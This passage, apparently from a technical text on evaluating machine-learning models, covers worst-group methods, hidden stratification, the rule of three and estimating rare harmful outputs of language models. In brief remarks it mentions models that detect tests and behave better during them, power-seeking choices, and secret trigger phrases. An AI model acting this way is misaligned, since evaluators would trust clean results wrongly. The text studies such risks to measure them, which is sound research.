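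Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a similar result for training. Given a list of H candidate rules and a list of G groups, which may overlap, their algorithm produces one predictor whose risk in every group exceeds that of the best rule for that group by at most a constant times

√( ln(H × G) / n_g )

where n_g is the number of training cases in the group. The predictor may have to combine several rules, because the best rule for one group can be a bad one for another. This guarantee is relative. If no rule on the list recognises urgent cases well, the predictor can satisfy the theorem and still miss most of them.

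### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the highest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all examples. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each update to the model by the weight of the example's group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on three data sets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. One of them, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way was right on 97.3% of test images overall, but on only 60.0% in its worst group.

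Changing the objective was not enough, because large networks fitted nearly every training example in every group. The worst group's training loss was already close to zero, so group DRO had little left to reduce. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Group DRO worked much better once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. They improved it further by adding a term that resembles a generalisation bound, C/√n_g, to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. The term makes the algorithm give small groups more weight, and it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

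The table gives each method's results with its best settings. In the third data set, models predict whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

| Data set | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
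| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

These are large gains for the worst groups. Sagawa and colleagues describe the loss of average accuracy as small, but on Waterbirds the total error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%. If the worst group under ordinary training was waterbirds on land, which are 1.2% of the images, then group DRO made about 12 additional errors elsewhere for each error it avoided in that group. That is worthwhile if the avoided errors are like missed urgent cases in the triage example, each of which does 100 times as much harm as an error on a routine case, but not if all errors are equally harmful and the only aim is to reduce total harm.

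The method also needs a group label for every training example, although not for inputs in deployment.

### Multicalibration

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of needing urgent care should turn out to need it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a model can be calibrated for a group while treating some members of that group badly. If 10% of patients with chest pain need urgent care, a model that gives all of them a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated for that group but can't identify which of them need it.

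Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For each group and each predicted value v, the average true probability among members who receive v must lie within α of v. If the collection includes patients with chest pain who are also sweating, and 60% of those patients are urgent, the model can no longer give them all 10%. The algorithm searches for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs too much from the prediction, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds none.

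With N groups, each making up at least a share γ of the population, the number of training cases it needs is at most proportional to

ln N / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

As with separate bounds, adding more groups only slightly increases the number of cases required. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies that number by about 2.8, and halving α multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that part of this requirement is unavoidable, at least when error is averaged over predicted values. Halving the error can take eight times as many cases, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

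Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that a model can be multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. The squared error of its probabilities need be no more than 6α above that of the best predictor in any chosen comparison class. This guarantee is weak for rare events. If 1% of patients are urgent, a model that gives everyone a probability of 1% already has a squared error below 0.01, so the theorem is informative only if α is below about 0.0017, which requires an enormous number of cases. Real models may do much better than this bound.

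### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) doesn't require a list of groups. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines it as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, where α is now a share of cases. When α is 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average. No group that makes up at least a share α of the inputs can have an average loss above the CVaR, so an upper bound on CVaR also limits the average loss of every such group, including those nobody has thought of.

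The CVaR adds nothing with a 0-or-1 loss. If a model has a 1% error rate, its worst 1% of cases are its errors, so the average loss over those cases, the CVaR, is 1 for both model A and model B. The guarantee for a group is still R/p_g. With a loss that measures harm, the CVaR differs greatly between the two models. In the worst 1% of cases, model A does an average of 1.99 units of harm per case and model B does 50.5. In the worst 0.1%, the averages are 10.9 for model A and 100 for model B.

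*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) extends generalisation bounds to the average loss over the worst cases. These bounds need more data because only a small part of it carries information about those cases. In a bound from *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), the allowance for sampling error contains the factor 2/α, where α is the fraction of cases counted as the worst. If that allowance also shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases, a bound for the worst 1% needs 100 times as many cases as an equally precise bound for the worst 10%.

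### Groups that nobody had labelled

All these methods except CVaR start from a list of groups, and that list can easily leave out the group that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised groups of cases within a labelled class. Their most worrying example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

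A second model found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. From those roughly four misses, an evaluator could guarantee only that the miss rate for subtle fractures is below about 22%.

More recent work has found the same problem. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts. They then searched its test images for groups with low accuracy, using a version of Domino, a program that clusters images by their visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy was about 90% in most of the resulting groups but below 60% in some. Grouping the images by twenty recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, had not revealed any group with accuracy that low.

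In a test on skin lesions, Domino found a group on which the model's accuracy was 5%. The group contained 738 of 68,496 images, or 1.1%, so it almost exactly matches the example at the start of this section, a group on which the model is nearly always wrong but which barely changes the average. But 721 of the 738 lesions were benign, so nearly all of the errors were false alarms. Domino forms groups partly from the model's own predictions. In a collection with few cancers, a cluster of lesions that the model classifies as malignant will consist mostly of false alarms, even if those lesions have little else in common. The 5% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the average hides a distinct kind of lesion on which the model fails.

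A language model's average score can hide differences between languages and between countries. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models' performance in English and 13 other languages on questions that do not depend on local culture. Every model tested did better in English than in any other language, including Chinese and French. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A good average on a benchmark made up mostly of questions about the United States would be weak evidence of how well the models serve Ethiopian users.

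An evaluator can easily group users by language, but it is harder to group them by how well or in what style they write. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 language models the same requests in more and less fluent English. Improving one aspect of a request's fluency, such as vocabulary or organisation, by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. This effect is small, but someone who struggles with English will often score low on several aspects at once. Earlier work found larger differences when models had an explicit description of the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, report that Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6%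 when it had no description. They acknowledge that their invented users may have been caricatures.

The style of a patient's message can also affect triage decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o made the right decision in 91.7% of cases as originally written, compared with 90.5% for physicians. When the researchers made the patient's message more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. Part of this fall may have occurred because the rewriting changed the medical content. On cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the rewriting, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across changes of tone and gender, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. Both models are well behind current ones, so the numbers may not apply to newer models, but a hospital that checked its triage model's accuracy only by age, sex and race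 would not notice a problem of this kind.

In the test of ChatGPT Health, the tool displayed a message about crisis support in all 16 responses to a prompt describing a patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the same prompt also included normal blood test results. Few people would have thought to list suicidal patients with normal blood tests as a separate group. The average across emergencies in that test also hid a difference between conditions, since the advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about asthma but only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis.

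### Why the list cannot include everything

No model that makes errors can have a guarantee for every possible group, because the inputs it gets wrong are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point about calibration, where protecting every subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions. Someone therefore has to choose which groups to include, usually based on what the records contain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the categories in those records.

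People then tend to discover the missing group through the model's failures on it. A radiologist found the problem with chest drains by reviewing the pneumothorax cases that the model had missed and noticing how many had no drain. These cases were in a test set, so nobody was hurt. If a hospital had approved the model on its overall AUROC, the same pattern would have appeared in patients whose collapsed lungs went untreated.

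### Searching for failing groups

Developers can try to automate the radiologist's work of finding such groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group, or slice, whose risk exceeds the population risk by a set margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues partly detected the chest-drain problem with a simple clustering program. In its high-error cluster, 17% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, compared with 84% in its low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same program did not usefully separate the known groups.

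Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured how well several methods recover known failing groups. For each group, they took the best-matching slice that the method found and counted how many of the slice's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table gives the average share. Their own method, CB-SLICE, works only on networks that first predict human-readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use them to choose an answer. The other two methods ran on ordinary networks.

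| Data set | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95–1.00 |

Search does find some failing groups, and the best results are impressive. But the scores for all of the methods are inflated, because the researchers used the true groups to pick the best-matching slice. A developer with up to 20 slices and no list of true groups would have to work out which slices were real. On Waterbirds, about half of the ten most typical images in Domino's slice came from the failing group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. CB-SLICE also needs training images labelled with concepts that can describe the failure, so part of the original difficulty remains. *HiBug2* (2025) observes that real failures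 have no known right answer to compare a discovered slice against.

Clustering on a network's internal features may miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make these features insensitive to irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner records an image. If the features no longer contain that information, they cannot separate the affected images, even if the variation still causes errors.

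People then have to interpret what the search returns. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different users formed different hypotheses from the same slice. Even when a description fitted most images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images fitting that description. For example, a developer who sees a slice full of blurred X-rays may blame blur even if the model handles most blurred images well.

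Chance can also make a group's error rate look unusually high. If a model errs on 5% of all cases and an evaluator splits 50,000 of them at random into 1,000 groups of 50, the worst group will almost certainly contain at least eight errors, an apparent error rate of 16% or more. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore calls for separating the search for candidate groups from the test of whether they are real. Once an evaluator has described a suspicious group, she can collect new cases that fit the description and apply the ordinary test-set bound to them. In the example above, a new set of 50 cases would contain two or three errors on average, and she could drop the hypothesis that the group has a high error rate.

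The search can use only failures already in the labelled data. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, the triage test contains about one such patient, and a clustering program cannot form a group from a single error.

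## Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 10,000 triage cases will almost certainly miss a mistake that the model makes once in a million patients, but a hospital chain that treats a million patients a year should expect about one such mistake a year. Premise 5 requires the remaining failure rate to be small relative to the number of uses. To check this, an evaluator has to know the lowest failure rate her test can rule out.

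### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. At 95% confidence, the exact binomial bound from the first section is then the p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Hence

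p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, which Kaur credits to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a system with no failures in 10,000 triage cases could still fail up to 0.03% of the time, or 300 times in a million uses.

The chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

At a million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average. About 37% of days pass without one and some days have several, but the chance of a whole week without one is below 0.1%. At a billion uses a day, the same rate produces a thousand failures.

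A test of n cases with no failures puts an upper bound of about 3N/n on the expected number of failures in N uses. To show that a deployment will produce at most one failure on average, an evaluator therefore needs a failure-free test with three times as many cases as the deployment has uses. To show that the chance of any failure is below 5%, she needs nearly 60 times as many cases as uses.

These numbers apply when the evaluator draws her cases at random from all uses. The expected number of failures depends on exposure, the number of times the system meets a situation in which it could do the harm in question. Suppose a model can recommend a fatal dose only to patients who take a particular pair of drugs, and that one patient in 10,000 takes both. The model then has 100 exposures per million patients. If the evaluator tests it on 300 such patients and it makes no mistakes, its failure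 rate in that situation is at most about 1%, or about one expected failure per million patients. A random sample would need three million cases to establish this. As with urgent cases in the previous section, testing the situation directly takes far fewer, but the evaluator has to know in advance which situation to test.

### The driverless-car calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the best-known use of the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would need to cover to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than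 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that no deaths occur. If one does, the exact calculation raises the requirement to about 435 million. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers takes far more, 5 billion miles by a RAND estimate cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer about 44. The standard deviation of the second number is nearly 7, so a gap of 11 deaths only just reaches the usual 95% standard. *Automated Driving System Safety* also criticises such estimates for relying on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few fatal crashes,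 and proposes a method for totals between zero and ten.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

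There is less evidence on more serious crashes. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than the human benchmark predicts up to the end of March, a reduction of 94%. This implies about 3 crashes against an expected 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be smaller, but if the benchmark is right, it is at least about 84% at 95% confidence.

The mileage alone still proves little about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles, so an equally safe fleet would have a 5% chance of causing none. Waymo's summary doesn't count deaths separately, so it doesn't show that there were none. The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark, because the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile on those roads, more miles are needed to show that the fleet is safer.

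It is reasonable to expect that cars with far fewer serious crashes will also kill fewer people. But this is an inference from common failures to rarer ones, and it would miss a fault that kills without first causing many lesser crashes. These miles also don't refute Kalra and Paddock, who objected to collecting such evidence before release. Waymo collected it from cars already in service, an example of the staged release discussed in a later section.

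### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

The rule of three gives an upper bound, but an evaluator may have a narrower question. Suppose she suspects that a language model gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, and would accept a rate of 0.5%. She runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used collection called AdvBench, and sees no harmful answer. Kaur measures the evidence in this result by its likelihood ratio, the chance of a clean test at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower one. If p is the higher rate and r × p the lower, the ratio is

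((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

The evaluator multiplies her prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio to get her odds after the test. For p = 1% and r = 0.5, the ratio is about 0.073, so the safer model is nearly 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. If she gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the test, she should now give it about 7%.

The table repeats the calculation for rarer harms. The acceptable rate is always half the suspected rate, and the first three columns of results are for 520 prompts.

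| Suspected harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes | How many times likelier a pass is from the safer model | Belief in the higher rate after a pass, starting at 50% | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.30 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 50% | 460,514 |

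At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so it would be surprising to see none. At 0.01%, they should produce about 0.05, so a model with that rate and a model with half that rate would both almost certainly pass, and the test can hardly distinguish them. Setting the acceptable rate lower than half the suspected one would make little difference. Even a model that never fails would be only 1.05 times as likely to pass as one that fails 0.01% of the time.

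How far the odds need to shift depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad and the evaluator starts at even odds, then under Kaur's rule she should release the model only after a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts for a suspected rate of 1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Comparing two models is harder than judging one. Kaur estimates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts for each, her chance is 23%.

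Kaur also derives a boundary below which tests of this kind stop being useful. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 prompts, the lowest suspected rate for which a clean result would even halve the odds is

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

For harms rarer than this, Kaur argues, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The conclusion seems right for sufficiently rare harms, but the number depends on several choices. Requiring a tenfold shift in the odds raises the boundary to 4.6 in 100,000. Requiring only a halving of the odds, but comparing the suspected model with one that never fails, lowers it to 0.7 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumed budget, and a fairly conservative one for automated tests. Two studies described below used 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics and about three million answers from each model.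 A larger budget lowers the boundary in proportion if the additional trials are independent.

Test prompts are often not independent, because test writers produce many from one template, and a model that handles one version safely tends to handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for a formal bound.

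Published results don't always show what an evaluator counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. The true share of prompts that the test would flag lies between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence, but the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the report.

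### Better tests instead of longer ones

So far, the evaluator has relied on a fixed list of prompts. A skilled tester can adapt, and the same mathematics then applies to a whole campaign of testing. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds harmful behaviour in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of one clean campaign is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

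Suppose a testing campaign has a 90% chance of finding no harm in an acceptable model and a 10% chance of finding none in an unsafe one. A single clean campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable rather than unsafe by nine. For a suspected harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

If q₀ is 85% instead, the ratio is only 2/3. Five independent clean campaigns of this kind shift the odds by a factor of 7.6, less than one campaign of the better kind. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, no number of clean campaigns provides evidence. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, but they show why a high rate of successful attacks is a poor measure of a test's quality. A test is useful to the extent that it flags unsafe models more often than acceptable ones.

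To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a model that she knows to be unsafe and has to measure how often the campaign exposes it. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that she knows to be acceptable. A hundred prompts count as one trial if an expert chooses each based on the previous answer. If the model under test detects the test and behaves better during it, but the known unsafe model doesn't, her estimate of q₁ will be too high and she will trust a clean result too much.

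### Forecasting from the queries that come closest

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful doesn't show how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer. A language model samples its answers, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

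Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

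A simplified example uses only two of the ten points. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% then reduces −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces what remains by a third. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who has seen no query with a probability above one in 10,000 can thus predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

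The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes. If that shape is the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. No theorem guarantees that language models fit this case. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, and mainly by checking the forecasts.

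The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tested. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. The lower rate is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

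A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order, the rest were off by more than three on average. Many of these larger errors probably concerned probabilities so small that even a thousandfold mistake has little practical effect, because the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. But the method provides no confidence level, so a forecast isn't a bound. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make, and note that a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

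The misuse experiments mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, and didn't count other harmful answers. A developer can read this probability directly from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for key words. Their forecasts of when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

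They also used the method on ordinary instructions that give a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant, to forecast how often such an instruction would lead the model to choose a power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the sample has yet made the bad option more likely than not. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

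The worst query is not always the main concern. If each query receives one answer, the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure across all queries can be close to 1 even if the probability for each query is tiny. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, together have a 63% chance of producing at least one, although a developer who inspected any single query would see nothing alarming. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

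### Importance sampling over outputs

To estimate elicitation probabilities for whole answers, a developer has to sample a great many answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much can be missed by checking only one answer. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 more at random.

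| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 answers is harmful, so even with Llama-3.1-8B at 74%, a typical user who asked once could still be very likely to get a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on greedy answers but are 10 points apart after repeated sampling. By the rule of three, even a request with no harmful answer in 10,000 could have an elicitation probability of up to 0.03%.

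Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The researchers sample from a second model, the proposal, which resembles the original but gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. With k answers x₁ to x_k from the proposal, the estimated elicitation probability is

(1/k) × sum over i of [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

where P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) is 1 if a judge rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the reweighting that an evaluator can use when the mix of cases changes, applied to answers instead of patients. Here she can calculate the ratio exactly because both models assign a probability to every answer.

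Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal once in 10, and each harmful answer is 1/1,000 as likely to come from the original as from the proposal. Among 500 answers from the proposal, about 50 are harmful. Each counts for 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who took 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

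In this idealised example, direct sampling would need more than 500,000 answers, a thousand times as many, to reach the same precision. In practice, the method reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20. Real ratios vary from answer to answer, and a few large ones can dominate the average, so the estimate is noisier than in the example. Angell and colleagues choose their proposal to limit this variation, because a model that gives harmful answers very readily may give ones that the original rarely would.

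The formula gives the right estimate on average only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can. If it never produces some kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves that kind out, and nothing in the sample reveals the omission. Angell and colleagues avoid this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal. But a kind of harmful answer that the proposal produces very rarely can still be missing from 1,000 samples, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

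The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer, so the evidence that the estimates are accurate mainly covers probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher. The method can also return estimates such as 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by sampling. A developer should treat such numbers as a sign that the risk is low, not as measurements.

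Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45% in the worst of the 25 versions. So a precise estimate for one wording is weak evidence of what will happen when another user words the same request differently.

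The researchers therefore combined their estimates with extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had done, to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. The predictions from 30% of the rephrased requests agreed well with the other 70%. But the researchers split the rephrased requests at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both parts. Predicting risk across such a split is easier than predicting the risk of requests on new subjects.

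### Low-probability estimation over inputs

Both methods above need queries that an evaluator already has. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead ask how often a random input would make a model produce a given output. Their models always choose the most likely next token, so all the randomness is in the input. To measure the true probabilities for comparison, they used very small transformers with one to four layers, inputs with independently drawn tokens, and single-token outputs. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, and selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for most targets to appear even once under direct sampling.

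One family of methods uses importance sampling again, this time over inputs. It searches for inputs that favour the target token, samples them more often and reweights the results. The other family, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activity just before the output, and estimates how much of the distribution of that activity lies in the region that would produce the target token. It doesn't need to find any input that produces the target.

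The better of the two extrapolation methods, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each record of internal activity into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain very rare events. The estimate is the share of these artificial records that would produce the target. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

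Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation, and that both beat direct sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs sometimes can't work. Suppose a model scrambles its input into a number called a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because all possible hashes are about equally likely. A model with a secret trigger phrase poses a similar problem for a tester who can't guess the phrase.

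The ranking of the methods depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as much as one ten times too high. The score is also undefined for an estimate of exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts estimates of zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Without the adjustment, the methods that search for inputs often found none for the rarest targets and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest events.

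Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many artificial records of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the event, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that survive each stage gives the estimate. If a tenth survive each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion, even though no single stage had to find a rare event.

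When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model would usually prefer overestimates, although an estimate that is always too high could lead her to reject every model.

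Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. If an event occurs once in a billion inputs, 4.3 billion random inputs produce only about four examples, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic and not a certification. Its artificial records may not correspond to any text that a user could type, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for models of modern size.

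### What the estimates assume

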